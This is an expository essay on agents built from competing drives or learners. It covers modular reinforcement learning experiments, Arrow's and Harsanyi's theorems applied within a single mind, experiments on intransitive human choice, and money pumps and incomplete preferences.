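The model of the mice also has a common scale, although nothing in it computes what food or water is worth. Hunger and thirst both deepen hollows in the same surface. The researchers measure each in units of a typical session's worth of drops, then multiply both by the same factor. This makes their effects on the mouse's behaviour comparable, but a drive's influence can differ from the need behind it. In the laser experiments, activating the thirst neurons of a mouse that had already drunk its fill gave thirst enough influence to make the mouse drink, although its need for water had not increased.

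## What happens when an agent is built from competing learners?

Programmers can build an agent whose hunger and thirst learn separately, which nobody can do with a mouse. They can also choose the decision rule and the size of each part's rewards, then observe how the whole agent behaves.

These agents use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and receives numbers called rewards. A policy is a rule that gives an action for each situation, or state. The Q-value of an action is the total future reward to expect from taking it now and following a certain policy afterwards. Later rewards usually count for less:

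*Q* = expected value of (*r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …)

where *r*₀ is the immediate reward, *r*₁ the next one, and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 10 is worth 9 when it comes one step later.

An ordinary reinforcement learning agent has one reward, so its designer must decide in advance how much a drink is worth compared with a meal. *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Russell and Zimdars, 2003) divides the agent into several learners, each with its own reward. Each learner gives every available action a Q-value, and the agent takes the action with the highest total Q-value.

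### Why a donkey might wait for ever

Whether this works depends on what each learner assumes about the future. In Q-learning, a learner scores an action as if it would control every later choice itself. In Sarsa, another standard method, it scores the action by what the agent really does next. After each step, the learner moves its old score a little way towards one of these targets:

- Q-learning: *r* + γ × (the learner's highest Q-value in the next state)
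- Sarsa: *r* + γ × (the learner's Q-value for the action the agent takes next)

Suppose a programmer builds Buridan's ass with one learner for food and one for water. Food, on the left, is worth 10 to the food learner, and water, on the right, is worth 8 to the water learner. The donkey can go left, go right or wait. The trial ends when it reaches the food or the water, and the discount factor γ is 0.9.

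| | Left | Right | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food learner, Q-learning | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| Water learner, Q-learning | 0 | 8 | 7.2 |
| Sum | 10 | 8 | 16.2 |
| Food learner, Sarsa | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| Water learner, Sarsa | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Sum | 10 | 8 | 9 |

With Q-learning, the donkey waits. The food learner gives waiting a 9 because the donkey could eat on the next turn, and the water learner gives it a 7.2 because the donkey could drink then. The sum of these scores counts both eating and drinking, though the donkey can't do both. The scores are the same on the next turn, so the donkey waits again, and it never eats or drinks.

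This is a version of an example from *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* by Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues (2017). They show that the agent gets stuck whenever γ times the sum of the two rewards is more than the larger reward, which here means any γ above about 0.56. They also point out that, unlike in the old puzzle, a coin toss wouldn't help. Waiting has the highest score, so the donkey has no tie to break.

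With Sarsa, the donkey eats. The food learner still gives waiting a 9, since the meal would come one turn later. But the water learner gives it 0, because after waiting the donkey would go left and get no water. If the donkey started by waiting, its scores for waiting would fall with each unrewarded turn until eating scored higher.

The result is general, and Laroche and colleagues give a short proof. The learners' Sarsa targets add up to the total reward plus γ times the summed Q-value of the agent's next action. The agent always picks the action with the highest summed Q-value. (We can ignore the occasional random moves that such agents make while learning.) So the sum changes exactly as it would for one Q-learner that received all the rewards. Such a learner finds the best policy if it has enough experience in a small enough world.

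The proof requires every learner to see the whole state. If the food learner can't see the water, it can't predict when the donkey will turn towards it, and the learners may never settle on stable scores. When the proof applies, a donkey with two Sarsa learners ends up behaving like a donkey with one learner and one goal, so in this case an observer can't tell from behaviour whether the agent has real parts.

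Q-learners can get stuck even when their goals are compatible. In another of Laroche and colleagues' examples, an agent in a maze has a wall to its south and a piece of fruit two moves away in each of the other three directions, with a separate learner for each fruit. Moving towards one fruit means moving away from the other two, so if γ is above 0.5, the agent bumps into the wall forever, even though it could collect all three.

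They also tested a simplified Pac-Man game with up to 75 pieces of fruit and two ghosts that move at random. Learners that each assumed they would control the agent's future moves got stuck when γ was high. With a low γ they scored well, but became unstable when noise was added. Learners that assumed future moves would be random avoided fruit near the ghosts, because random moves there would often run into a ghost. Learners that predicted the agent's choices scored well, even with noise, although none had information about the whole game.

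### One network against four

Dulberg and colleagues compared the two kinds of agent on a task that resembles staying alive. Each agent moved around a grid that contained four resources, each most plentiful in a different place. The agent had four internal levels, like an animal's levels of water or sugar, which fell a little with every step and rose when the agent reached the matching resource. Each level started at 0.5 and had a target of 5. The agent had 30,000 steps to learn, without being reset.

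One version rewarded a single neural network for reducing a combined measure of how far the four levels were from their targets. The other used four smaller networks, one for each need, and added their Q-values. Each version had about 1.09 million parameters in total, and every network received the same surroundings and all four levels as input.

The single network needed a period of random movement at the start, and performed better the longer this lasted. With almost no random movement, the four networks matched or outperformed the best single network. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that each network's pursuit of its own need served as exploration for the others. When the thirst network has the most influence, the agent goes to places the hunger network would never have chosen, and the hunger network learns what is there.

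The researchers also changed the task halfway through by fixing the fourth level at 20, a value the agent had never encountered. The four networks kept controlling the other three levels, but the single network lost control of them and did not clearly recover.

This second result is hard to interpret because the two versions had different rewards. For the single network, the researchers raised each level's distance from its target to the fourth power, added the results and took the square root. Each small network used only the square of its own distance. Suppose the fourth level is stuck 15 units from its target, and the agent corrects another level that is one unit off. The small network for that level receives a reward of 1, while the single network receives only about 0.002. Before the change, the single network would also have received 1 if every other level was on target. If the stuck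 level stayed in the formula, as the researchers' description suggests, the single network may have failed because its reward nearly vanished. A different formula might have prevented this without dividing the agent.

The four networks were also Q-learners, so they could make the donkey's mistake. But γ was only 0.5, the value that worked best for the single network. With that γ, the donkey would score waiting at 9 and go to eat. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how such networks would do at tasks that require more foresight.

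A larger study by the same group, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), ran simulations in a variety of environments. The divided agents again explored without outside prompting, coped better with changing conditions, and still did well as the number of needs grew. The study suggests that these advantages may explain why people have often described themselves as having several selves. The simulations make that explanation more plausible by showing that a divided agent can look after itself better, but they aren't evidence about how human minds are built.

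Adding scores is also a mild form of contest, because each learner only outputs scores and can't block another learner or gain anything by inflating them. Accumulators in the brain, by contrast, suppress one another, and in Nietzsche's account each drive wants to be master. Because every need had the same target and the same formula, the researchers didn't have to decide how to weigh hunger against thirst.

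### A rabbit, a wolf and an arbitrator

In *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning*, Simpkins and Isbell (2019) wanted programmers to be able to build agents from each other's learners without rewriting them. They tested this with a simulated rabbit on a five-by-five grid with a wolf and one piece of food, which reappeared somewhere else whenever the rabbit ate it.

The food learner received a reward of 1 for a meal and −0.1 for each step without one. The wolf learner received −1 when the wolf caught the rabbit and 0.1 for each step on which it didn't. Dividing the task meant that each learner dealt with only 625 possible placements of the rabbit and either the wolf or the food, rather than the 15,625 possible placements of all three on the grid.

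The researchers then multiplied the wolf learner's rewards by ten, as if its designer had chosen a larger scale. Suppose the rabbit is next to the food and the wolf is some way off. The food learner scores a step towards the food at 1.0 and a step away at 0.2, while the wolf learner scores them at 0.3 and 0.4. The sums are 1.3 and 0.6, so the rabbit eats. After the multiplication they are 4.0 and 4.2, so it moves away from the food. In the experiment, a rabbit that added scores did worse after the change, even though its learners used Sarsa, which makes the rabbit maximise the total reward. The wolf learner's rewards now had ten times as much weight in that total.

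Simpkins and Isbell's alternative was an arbitrator that learns which learner should pick the move in each state. Multiplying a learner's rewards by ten doesn't change which move it scores highest, so it still picks the same move, and the change didn't hurt the rabbit's performance. With the original rewards, this rabbit scored about as well as the one that added its learners' scores. It also did equally well whether its learners used Sarsa or Q-learning.

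The arbitrator needs its own reward to learn which learner to put in charge. Simpkins and Isbell say this reward should represent the "greater good". They set it to 1 for a step on which the rabbit ate, 0 for one on which the wolf caught it, and 0.5 for any other. A meal therefore gains as much over an uneventful step as a death loses, so an even chance of either is as good as an uneventful step, ignoring later steps. Simpkins and Isbell still had to decide how much eating matters compared with being eaten, but they did so once, in the arbitrator's reward, instead of by matching the learners' scales.

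The arbitrator largely brings back the single goal. Simpkins and Isbell describe it as a special module that relaxes the ban on dictators, and they adopt it partly because of a proof that no way of combining the learners' preferences has every property one would want. The arbitrator can't find food or escape a wolf by itself, so Dennett could accept it as a homunculus with a narrow job. But it judges the other parts by its own standard, much as reason does in Plato, and according to the no-ruler claim, no part of us does that.

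The experiment also favoured the arbitrator, because its reward was the same measure the researchers used to judge the rabbits, while the rabbit that added scores was never rewarded on that measure. But the arbitrator can't always pursue its own goal, because it can only choose a move that some learner ranks first. A step that was second best for both food and safety might be the best overall, but the arbitrator couldn't choose it.

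### Do several drives rule out a single reward?

According to *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025), having several drives does not by itself rule out a single reward, because a fixed formula can combine them into one number. If the drives' weights change with circumstances, so that water matters more in the heat, the designer can include the temperature in the state and keep a single reward.

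The paper's better reason for keeping drives separate is that bodies have lethal limits. A donkey dying of thirst gains nothing from a tenth meal. A drive therefore works more like a minimum to meet than an amount to maximise. A designer could try to imitate this with a huge penalty for crossing a limit, but an agent that maximises average reward would still accept a small enough risk of death for a large enough gain.

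Some recent agents have parts that compete over how to reach a shared goal. *Insect-inspired modular architectures as inductive biases for reinforcement learning* (Staples, 2026) describes an agent that had to reach food while avoiding obstacles and a predator. Four controllers, for stabilising, avoiding, approaching and exploring, each proposed a movement, and an arbiter learned how much weight to give each proposal. The arbiter usually gave almost all the weight to one proposal.

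Over six runs, this agent's average score was about −2,800, compared with −3,800 for an undivided network with a memory and −4,700 for one without (scores nearer zero are better). But its scores varied more between runs, by about 960 points either side of the average, so six runs are too few to show that it is reliably better. All its parts learned from the same reward, so the controllers competed to be useful to the whole agent.

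Jang and Kim (2025), in *An Arbitration Control for an Ensemble of Diversified DQN variants*, combined five learners that used different methods to play the same Atari games. The aim of each game and the reliability of its controls changed every 200,000 steps, and the agent gave more weight to learners that had recently made smaller prediction errors. It won about half of the comparisons across 26 games, more than any rival. Weighting learners by their recent accuracy is sensible when they all predict the same thing, but it wouldn't settle a conflict between hunger and thirst, because a thirst learner may predict drinks perfectly even when the animal needs to eat.

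### Voting with a budget

A decision rule could instead give each part a fixed amount of influence, whatever the size of its rewards. Ecoffet and Lehman (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, tried this with learners that represented moral theories. Each learner gets the same number of votes to cast for or against any action over a series of decisions. The agent multiplies each learner's votes by its own degree of belief in that learner's theory and takes the action with the highest total.

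Their tests used versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is heading for a group of people. In one version, the agent can push a large man in front of the trolley, switch it to a track with two people on it, or do nothing. The utilitarian learner counts everyone who comes to harm. The deontological learner counts only harm that the agent causes, and treats pushing the man as especially bad. If there are ten people in the group, the scores are:

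| | Push | Switch | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian learner | −1 | −2 | −10 |
| Deontological learner | −4 | −1 | 0 |

Apart from minor glitches in training, the voting agent never chose switching, even though switching looks like a good compromise because it is close to the best option for both learners. If the agent has 51% belief in utilitarianism, the utilitarian learner can spend its whole budget on pushing, and the other learner can't outvote it.

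In the classic version, where the only choice is between switching and doing nothing, the agent also ignored how much was at stake. The theory with more weight won whether the trolley threatened a few people or many. The agent became more sensitive to the stakes when the learners had to make two decisions from one budget of votes without knowing how serious the second would be. They then had a reason to save votes when little was at stake in the first decision.

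These learners compete more intensely than learners whose Q-values are added together, because they train against each other and vote tactically. Ecoffet and Lehman suggest, but didn't test, that a learner might create emergencies to make its rival use up votes.

To prevent tactical voting, they computed each learner's votes directly from its Q-values, rescaled so that every learner's values varied by a similar amount. This agent did choose to switch when its beliefs in the two theories were nearly equal. But adding a "doomsday" option, which neither learner would ever choose, could change its decision between the other options. Doomsday was so bad that it made the utilitarian learner's Q-values vary much more, so the rescaling shrank that learner's preferences among the other options. Adding up the rescaled votes also gives a weighted sum of Q-values, so if the weights settle down and the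 learners use Sarsa, the agent is again equivalent to a single learner that maximises one total reward.

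## Can one utility function describe what the parts choose together?

An agent that adds up its parts' scores can behave exactly like an agent with a single goal. But a mind may settle its conflicts in other ways, and some of those ways lead to choices that no utility function fits, even when each part is consistent.

As an illustration, suppose Nina gets home on a Friday with three drives and three ways to spend the evening. She can eat a takeaway alone in her room, watch a film on the sofa with her flatmate, or go to a party where there will be a few snacks. Her drives agree about the facts, such as how much food the party will have, and differ only in how they score the options. (Parts with different beliefs raise further problems, which come up later.)

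| | A: takeaway | B: film | C: party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunger | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Rest | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Company | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Sum | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Sum, with rest's scores multiplied by ten | 12 | 21 | 3 |

Suppose that whenever Nina compares two options, the drive with the most at stake decides. Between the takeaway and the film, hunger has two points at stake and the other drives have one each, so she chooses the takeaway. Between the film and the party, rest has the most at stake, so she chooses the film. Between the party and the takeaway, company has the most at stake, so she chooses the party. No utility function can describe this preference cycle, because the takeaway would need a higher utility than the film, the film a higher utility than the party, and the party a higher utility than the takeaway.

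If the drives vote instead, Nina's choices form the same cycle in reverse. Rest and company outvote hunger to choose the film over the takeaway. Hunger and company choose the party over the film, and hunger and rest choose the takeaway over the party.

Adding the scores gives each option a single number, so it can't produce a cycle. Here it produces a three-way tie. But if we multiply rest's scores by ten, the film comes first and the party last.

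A cycle also doesn't determine what Nina does when all three options are available. She could compare two of them and then compare the winner with the third, but Vienneau (2010), in *Faustian Agents*, warns that the result of voting on pairs depends on the order of the comparisons. For Nina, the option left out of the first comparison wins, whether the drives vote or the drive with the most at stake decides, so she goes to the party if she considers it last.

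Spinoza's text doesn't settle whether the strongest single affect wins or all the affects combine into a net force. The difference matters because a mind's preferences can form a cycle, like Nina's, if the strongest affect wins, but not if the mind adds up the forces for and against each option.

### Arrow's theorem in a single mind

The Marquis de Condorcet described the voting cycle in 1785, for three voters rather than three drives. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the trouble goes well beyond majority voting. He was thinking of societies, but we can apply his theorem to Nina by treating her drives as the citizens. The question is then whether any rule can turn the drives' rankings into one overall ranking while meeting five conditions. In the form in which they appear in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014), they are:

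- Unrestricted domain: the rule works for every combination of rankings that the drives could have.
- Social ordering: the result is always a ranking from better to worse, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- Weak Pareto: if every drive prefers one option to another, so does Nina.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: how Nina ranks the takeaway against the film depends only on how each drive ranks those two, whatever the drives make of the party.
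- Non-dictatorship: there is no drive whose preferences Nina always shares.

Arrow proved that if there are at least two drives and at least three options, no rule meets all five.

A group of drives is decisive if Nina prefers one option to another whenever every drive in the group does. The proof shows that any decisive group of more than one drive contains a smaller decisive group. By the Pareto condition, all three drives together are decisive. Suppose that one evening hunger ranks the options A, B, C, while rest and company both rank them B, C, A. Every drive prefers B to C, so Nina does too. If she ranks A at least as high as B, she must prefer A to C, although hunger is the only drive that does. If she ranks B above A, she agrees with rest and company against hunger. Either way, her preference on one pair of options matches that of a smaller group against all the other drives. By independence,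 it will do so again whenever the drives divide in the same way on that pair, and a similar argument extends this to every other pair, so the smaller group is decisive. If that group is rest and company, we can split it again, until a single drive is decisive and therefore a dictator.

Every decision rule therefore fails at least one of the conditions. Majority voting does not guarantee a ranking. A mind with a master drive, which Gemes finds in Nietzsche, can meet every condition except the last.

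Another rule gives an option two points for each drive that ranks it first and one point for each drive that ranks it second. This always produces a ranking, but it violates independence. On Friday, Nina's drives give the takeaway and the film 3 points each. Suppose the party then runs out of snacks, and hunger moves the party from second place to last. The film moves up to second in hunger's ranking, gains a point and beats the takeaway, although no drive has changed how it ranks the film against the takeaway.

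Bhat, Isbell and Mateas (2006), in *On the Difficulty of Modular Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Partial Programming*, applied the same reasoning to agents built from several learners. These learners supply Q-values, which contain more information than rankings because they also show how much better one action is than another. As Simpkins and Isbell summarise the result, with three or more actions, no rule for choosing an action from the learners' Q-values can meet five requirements at once. The rule should accept any set of learners, follow them when they are unanimous, satisfy independence, have no dictator and be scale-invariant, so that multiplying one learner's Q-values by ten does not change what the agent does.

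Adding Q-values is not scale-invariant, which is why the rabbit with rescaled rewards did worse. Multiplying them instead works if all the values are positive, because making one learner's values ten times larger makes every action's product ten times larger and leaves their order unchanged. But two negative numbers have a positive product. If two learners both score one action at −1 and another at −3, the products are 1 and 9, so the agent takes the action that both learners scored lower.

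Bhat and colleagues recommended what they called a benevolent dictator, an idea that Simpkins and Isbell later turned into the rabbit's arbitrator.

### Do people choose in circles?

The mathematician Kenneth May thought that people's preferences might go in circles for the same reason as a committee's. He tested this in the early 1950s with 62 college students and three imaginary marriage partners. Moscati (2004), in *Early Experiments in Consumer Demand Theory*, gives the details. May described the partners so that three criteria ranked them in rotation:

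| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | X | Y | Z |
| Beauty | Y | Z | X |
| Wealth | Z | X | Y |

The students compared two partners at a time, with different pairs on different occasions, and could not answer that they were indifferent. Seventeen of them (27%) preferred X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. May argued that they chose whichever partner was better on two of the three criteria. In *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns* (1954), he concluded that utility theory could not describe many people's preferences even approximately.

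Someone who tossed a coin for each pair would produce a cycle a quarter of the time, so the figure of 27% is weak evidence on its own. The direction of the cycles is better evidence, because all 17 ran the way that majority voting among the criteria predicts, whereas coin tosses would have sent about half of them the other way. This also partly answers critics who blamed the cycles on students having no way to express indifference, since indifferent students choosing at random would also have produced cycles in both directions. But some of the students may not have cared much and counted criteria only to break a tie.

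May's students chose between each pair only once, so he couldn't tell how many would have repeated their cycles. In a study published in 1957, the sociologist Arnold Rose asked 74 students which crime was more serious in every pair from a list of 13, then asked them again two months later. All but three students produced at least one cycle, but more than 90% of the cycles in the first round did not recur in the second. Rose attributed the ones that disappeared to carelessness. Those that recurred involved crimes that the students had originally judged to be about equally serious.

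Andreas Papandreou tested a looser form of transitivity, based on how often people choose one option over another. His 18 students chose among bundles of four tickets, such as three for basketball and one for the symphony. In at least 704 of 810 cases he found no reason to reject transitivity, although he didn't know how reliable his statistical test was. Cycles also had little chance to appear, because each set of three bundles contained different mixtures of the same two activities. May's options, by contrast, had rotated in rank across three criteria.

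More recent experiments also give mixed results. In *Transitive Mate Preferences*, people chose repeatedly between pairs of possible romantic partners, and four models that require transitivity explained their choices better overall than four that allow cycles. But in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, Butler and Pogrebna (2018) designed lotteries so that, roughly speaking, the first usually paid more than the second, the second more than the third, and the third more than the first. For some sets of lotteries, a cycle was the most common pattern, even after they allowed for careless choices.

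People can therefore choose in circles, especially when different considerations favor different options, but many of the cycles that researchers record are probably mistakes. Most students in May's experiment chose transitively, but this doesn't show that most minds lack competing parts, because a student who carefully weighed all three criteria would have chosen consistently, and so would one who cared only about beauty.

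### Harsanyi's weighted sum

Arrow's conditions leave out how strong the preferences are and how an agent chooses among gambles. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved a more encouraging theorem by bringing in gambles. He too was writing about societies, but the theorem applies to any whole with parts. Suppose that each of Nina's drives maximises expected utility, and so does Nina. Suppose also that if every drive finds one gamble at least as good as another, Nina does too. Then her utility function must have the form

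*U* = *w*₁*u*₁ + *w*₂*u*₂ + *w*₃*u*₃

where *u*₁, *u*₂ and *u*₃ are the utility functions of hunger, rest and company, and *w*₁, *w*₂ and *w*₃ are their weights, none of them negative. (There may also be a constant, which makes no difference to her choices.)

If two gambles give every drive the same average score, every drive is indifferent between them, so Nina must be indifferent too. Her utility for a gamble can therefore depend only on these averages. A coin toss between two gambles gives each drive an average halfway between its averages for the two. Since Nina maximises expected utility, her utility for the coin toss is also halfway between her utilities for the two gambles, and the same reasoning applies to uneven odds. Only a weighted sum of the drives' averages, with or without a constant, has this property.

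The theorem assumes that Nina already maximises expected utility, so it doesn't show that a mind with several drives will be coherent. Some rules that look sensible violate this assumption. Suppose she judges each option by how well it suits her least satisfied drive. Dinner scores 4 for hunger and 0 for rest, while a nap scores 0 for hunger and 4 for rest. The lowest score is 0 in both cases, so she is indifferent between them. A coin toss between them gives each drive an average of 2, so she prefers the toss to either option. This violates von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence condition, which implies that a toss between two equally good options is as good as either. But preferring the toss is a way of being fair to both drives, just as a parent might toss a coin to decide which child sits in the front seat. Peter Diamond made an objection of this kind to Harsanyi in 1967.

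Harsanyi's theorem also doesn't explain where the weights come from. If we multiply rest's utility numbers by ten and divide its weight by ten, Nina's choices stay the same, so a weight means nothing until we fix a unit of utility for each drive. Even with fixed units, the weights may not be unique (Danan 2022, *Partial Utilitarianism*).

Nina's Friday evening is an example. If hunger and company each have a weight of 1 and rest has a weight of 10, the totals for the three options are 12, 21 and 3. If hunger and company have no weight and rest has a weight of 9, the totals are 9, 18 and 0. Lowering every weight by 1 takes 3 off each total, because the three drives' scores for each option add up to 3. Nina would therefore make the same choices in both cases, including among gambles on these options, so an observer couldn't tell from her choices whether hunger and company have a small weight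 or none.

The theorem is also limited to one set of preferences at a time. If the drives' preferences change, Nina's utility is still a weighted sum, but Danan notes that the weights can change arbitrarily. Rest might count for ten times as much as hunger on Friday and for almost nothing on Saturday without violating any of Harsanyi's assumptions. A utility function would still describe her choices on each evening, but there might be no single set of weights that describes the whole weekend.

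Philippe Mongin closed this gap in 1994. He considered a rule that turns the drives' utility numbers into a ranking for the whole. Suppose the whole again maximises expected utility and isn't indifferent to everything. Suppose also that its ranking of any two gambles depends only on the drives' numbers for those two, and that it is indifferent between them whenever every drive is. Then the weights stay fixed whatever the drives' preferences are. If the rule also treats all drives alike, the weights are equal. But with fixed weights, multiplying rest's numbers by ten can change what Nina does. Mongin's rule therefore works only if the sizes of different drives' numbers can already be meaningfully compared, and it doesn't explain how the drives came to be comparable.

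### Is a person like a committee?

Kavka (1991), in *Is Individual Choice Less Problematic than Collective Choice?*, writes that philosophers and economists commonly accept that groups have trouble choosing rationally, but assume that a person's choices reveal underlying values that a utility function can measure. This contrast is hard to defend if a person is something like a group.

The economists Ian Steedman and Ulrich Krause applied Arrow's theorem to a single person in their 1986 chapter "Goethe's Faust, Arrow's Possibility Theorem and the Individual Decision-Taker". Faust complains that two souls live in his breast. Krause later used the word "character" for the method by which a person gets from several conflicting rankings to a choice. Faust can still choose despite Arrow's theorem, because he can have a character that breaks one of the theorem's conditions. As Vienneau understands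 Krause's model, the rankings can also change with experience, so even a fixed character need not produce fixed choices.

It is less clear that a person's character ought to meet Arrow's conditions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Arrow called them value judgements that express the sovereignty of citizens. A society that ignores everyone except one citizen treats the rest unjustly, but Nina does her hunger no injustice if she always chooses rest over food, however bad this may be for her health. Still, someone who holds the contest model can't give up non-dictatorship so easily, because the model treats it as a description of how minds work, not as a demand for fairness.

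The philosopher Susan Hurley made a different objection in 1985. She argued that value judgements about a thing depend on what it is like, so they can't differ unless the thing does. May's partner X, for example, ranks last for beauty because of how X looks. Arrow's conditions require us to consider cases in which the same three partners look exactly the same but rank differently for beauty, and on Hurley's view there are no such cases. She also argued that versions of the theorem that avoid varying the rankings face a similar difficulty.

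Hurley's objection is more convincing for criteria than for drives. Once Nina has eaten half the takeaway, hunger may rank the other half below the film, although the food hasn't changed. A defender of Hurley could reply that eating when hungry and eating when full are different options. But if every change in the drives creates new options, a condition that compares the same options before and after the change will never apply. Ian Little, an early critic of Arrow, objected to such comparisons for society in 1952. He saw no reason why the order that suits people's new tastes should resemble the order that suited their old ones.

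The two objections weaken Arrow's claim that every acceptable rule will fail for some set of rankings. They don't eliminate Nina's cycles, which occur on one evening with one set of rankings.

In *Plural identities and preference formation* (2014), Binder accepts that the problem arises within a person and shows that, if a part can have no view about some options, it can arise even when the parts never disagree. Suppose a woman who is both a parent and a violinist has four job offers. As a parent, she prefers the first job to the second and the third to the fourth. As a violinist, she prefers the second to the third and the fourth to the first. Each part has no view on the other pairs. If she follows whichever part has a view when the other has none, which seems reasonable, she prefers the first job to the second, the second to the third, the third to the fourth, and the fourth to the first.

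Binder solves this by restricting how the parts' preferences can fit together. If some part prefers one option to a second, and some part prefers the second to a third, then some part must also prefer the first to the third. She proves that a person whose values overlap in this way can form transitive preferences without letting one part decide everything. Perhaps many people's values overlap like this, since the same upbringing shaped all of a person's values, but the contest model doesn't guarantee it.

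Kavka argues that individual choice can be as troublesome as collective choice, and that a person's conflicting desires can trap her in something like a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does what is best for itself and both end up worse off. Suppose Nina is hungry and exhausted. Hunger keeps getting her up to cook and tiredness keeps sending her back to bed, so after two hours she has neither eaten nor slept. Both drives would have done better by taking turns, but a drive that gave way might have got nothing.

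This possibility is a problem for Harsanyi's theorem as well as Arrow's, because both assume that the whole follows its parts when they all agree. The maze agent with three fruit learners had the same problem when it kept bumping into the wall. Emil's nightly trips to the gas tap may be a human case. If a mind can get stuck this way, even a single utility function that describes what it does might not be a weighted sum of its parts' utility functions.

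### What could put the drives on one scale?

Arrow used only rankings because he thought it made no sense to compare the strength of one person's preferences with another's. He described a person's utility as "a psychic magnitude in his mind", and saw no way to add it to a magnitude in someone else's. If we could measure Nina's drives on a common scale, adding their scores would always give her a ranking. She would follow her drives when they agreed, no drive would have to be a dictator, and her ranking of the takeaway against the film would depend only on the scores for those two. This is consistent with Arrow's theorem because the rule uses more information than the rankings he allowed.

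Nina can compare what her drives have at stake and still choose in a circle, as she does when the drive with the most at stake decides. She avoids cycles if she instead adds up what all the drives have at stake.

Arrow's doubt is weaker for drives than for people, since Nina's drives share one brain and one body. If each drive pushes her towards each option with a certain force, and the forces add up, then her brain already puts the drives on one scale, even if no one can measure it. Researchers still dispute whether brains use such a scale. Even if they do, a drive's influence can differ from the need behind it, as it did when laser light activated the mice's thirst neurons.

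We could also try to find the scale by setting each drive's best option at 2 and its worst at 0. All Nina's drives already fit this pattern on Friday. But suppose she could also spend the night on an airport floor, which scores 0 for hunger, 0 for company and −18 for rest. Rest's scores now range over 20 points, so we have to divide them by ten to match the other drives. If we ignore a constant that doesn't affect the order, the takeaway now totals 2.1, the film 1.2 and the party 3. Adding an option Nina would never have taken sends her to the party, just as adding the "doomsday" option changed the voting agent's decision in the trolley problem.

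A standard from outside the drives would avoid this. Simpkins and Isbell gave their arbitrator its own reward, and a biologist might measure Nina's drives by how much each helps her survive. But using such a standard adds another goal. If the measure is survival, company counts only as far as it keeps Nina alive, which may not match how much it matters to her.

The remaining option is to ask Nina which trades she would accept. If she would give up one hour of sleep, but not two, for an extra hour with friends, we learn roughly how much rest counts against company in her choices. Economists find a single chooser's utility numbers in much the same way. This works only if her answers are consistent. If she would trade sleep for company, company for a meal, and that meal for less sleep than she gave up at the start, no set of weights fits her answers.

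## Do gaps in its preferences leave such a mind worse off?

Suppose Nina gives up an hour of sleep for an hour with friends, swaps the hour with friends for a meal, and swaps the meal for half an hour of sleep. She agreed to each trade because she preferred what she was getting, but she ends up with half an hour less sleep and nothing in return. If she repeats the trades ten times, she loses five hours. Philosophers call a series of trades like this a money pump, because in the usual version the victim pays a small sum at each step.

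The money pump, the standard argument that preference cycles do harm, assumes that the trades come in the right order and that Nina looks only one trade ahead. If she saw all three coming, she could stop after the first, because she would rather see her friends than end up with half an hour's sleep. Philosophers have designed more elaborate pumps that also work on some agents who plan ahead. Whether the trades harm her also depends on what she cares about. The philosopher Elliott Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, imagines an agent that pays to swap vanilla ice cream for strawberry, strawberry for chocolate, and chocolate for vanilla. It is wasting money if it cares only about flavours, but perhaps not if it has preferences about whole sequences of trades.

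A mind with several parts can avoid cycles by refusing any trade that would make one of its parts worse off. Its preferences will then have gaps, and it is less clear whether gaps do harm.

### A committee with vetoes

Suppose Owen, a cook, has one sub-agent that cares about his career and another that cares about his family. He could take a good job at a city restaurant with Sundays off, a job at a canteen in his parents' village, or a junior job at the city restaurant without Sundays off.

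| | Career | Family |
|---|---|---|
| Restaurant | 3 | 1 |
| Canteen | 0 | 3 |
| Junior post | 2 | 0 |

Owen changes jobs only if at least one part gains and neither part loses. If he starts at the restaurant, his career part vetoes the canteen and both parts veto the junior post, so he stays. If he starts at the canteen, his family part vetoes both of the other jobs, so he stays. If he starts in the junior post, he would move to the restaurant but not to the canteen. So the job he ends up in depends on where he started.

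Owen's preferences have a gap between the restaurant and the canteen, because a small pay rise at the restaurant wouldn't overcome his family part's objection to leaving the canteen. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, calls this the small improvement test and applies it to a student of Sartre's who had to choose between joining the Free French and staying with his elderly mother. A slightly better chance of being useful in the war wouldn't have settled the matter. Wang says most philosophers who work on such cases think better information wouldn't have settled it either, though a minority think that either one option is better or the two are equal, and the student just doesn't know which of these is true.

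The AI researcher John Wentworth argued in *Why Subagents?* (2019) that preferences like Owen's are consistent even though no utility function fits them. On his reading, someone with a gap between two options prefers to keep whichever one he has. Nobody can lead Owen back to a job he has left, because every move he accepts raises the total of his parts' scores.

But Owen might instead treat a gap as permission to choose either option. He could then leave the restaurant for the canteen, and a year later leave the canteen for the junior post. Neither move would go against his preferences, but he would end up in a job that both parts rank below the one he started with. He could also avoid this loss without going against his preferences, whereas Nina can get out of her cycle only by turning down a trade that looks better to her than what she has.

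### Do gaps show that a mind has parts?

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem needs completeness to get a single utility function. Without completeness, a set of utility functions can do the same job. An agent finds one gamble *X* at least as good as another, *Y*, if and only if

average of *u*(*X*) ≥ average of *u*(*Y*), for every *u* in the set

and it has a gap wherever two functions in the set disagree about which gamble is better. Nau (2006), in *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences*, proves a result of this kind for agents that have to judge probabilities as well as outcomes. The set he arrives at is convex, which means that it also contains every weighted average of its members. For Owen, it would contain his career function, his family function and every mixture of the two, such as 70% career and 30% family. The mixtures don't change his preferences, because whenever career and family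 agree, all the mixtures agree with them. Each mixture is a weighted sum of the kind in Harsanyi's theorem, so we can think of Owen as someone who has never fixed the weights.

Wentworth treats such a set as a committee whose members must all agree to any change. He argues that such a committee can represent any preferences that contain no cycles, and that the committee is finite if the number of options is finite. It needs at least two members to represent Owen's preferences.

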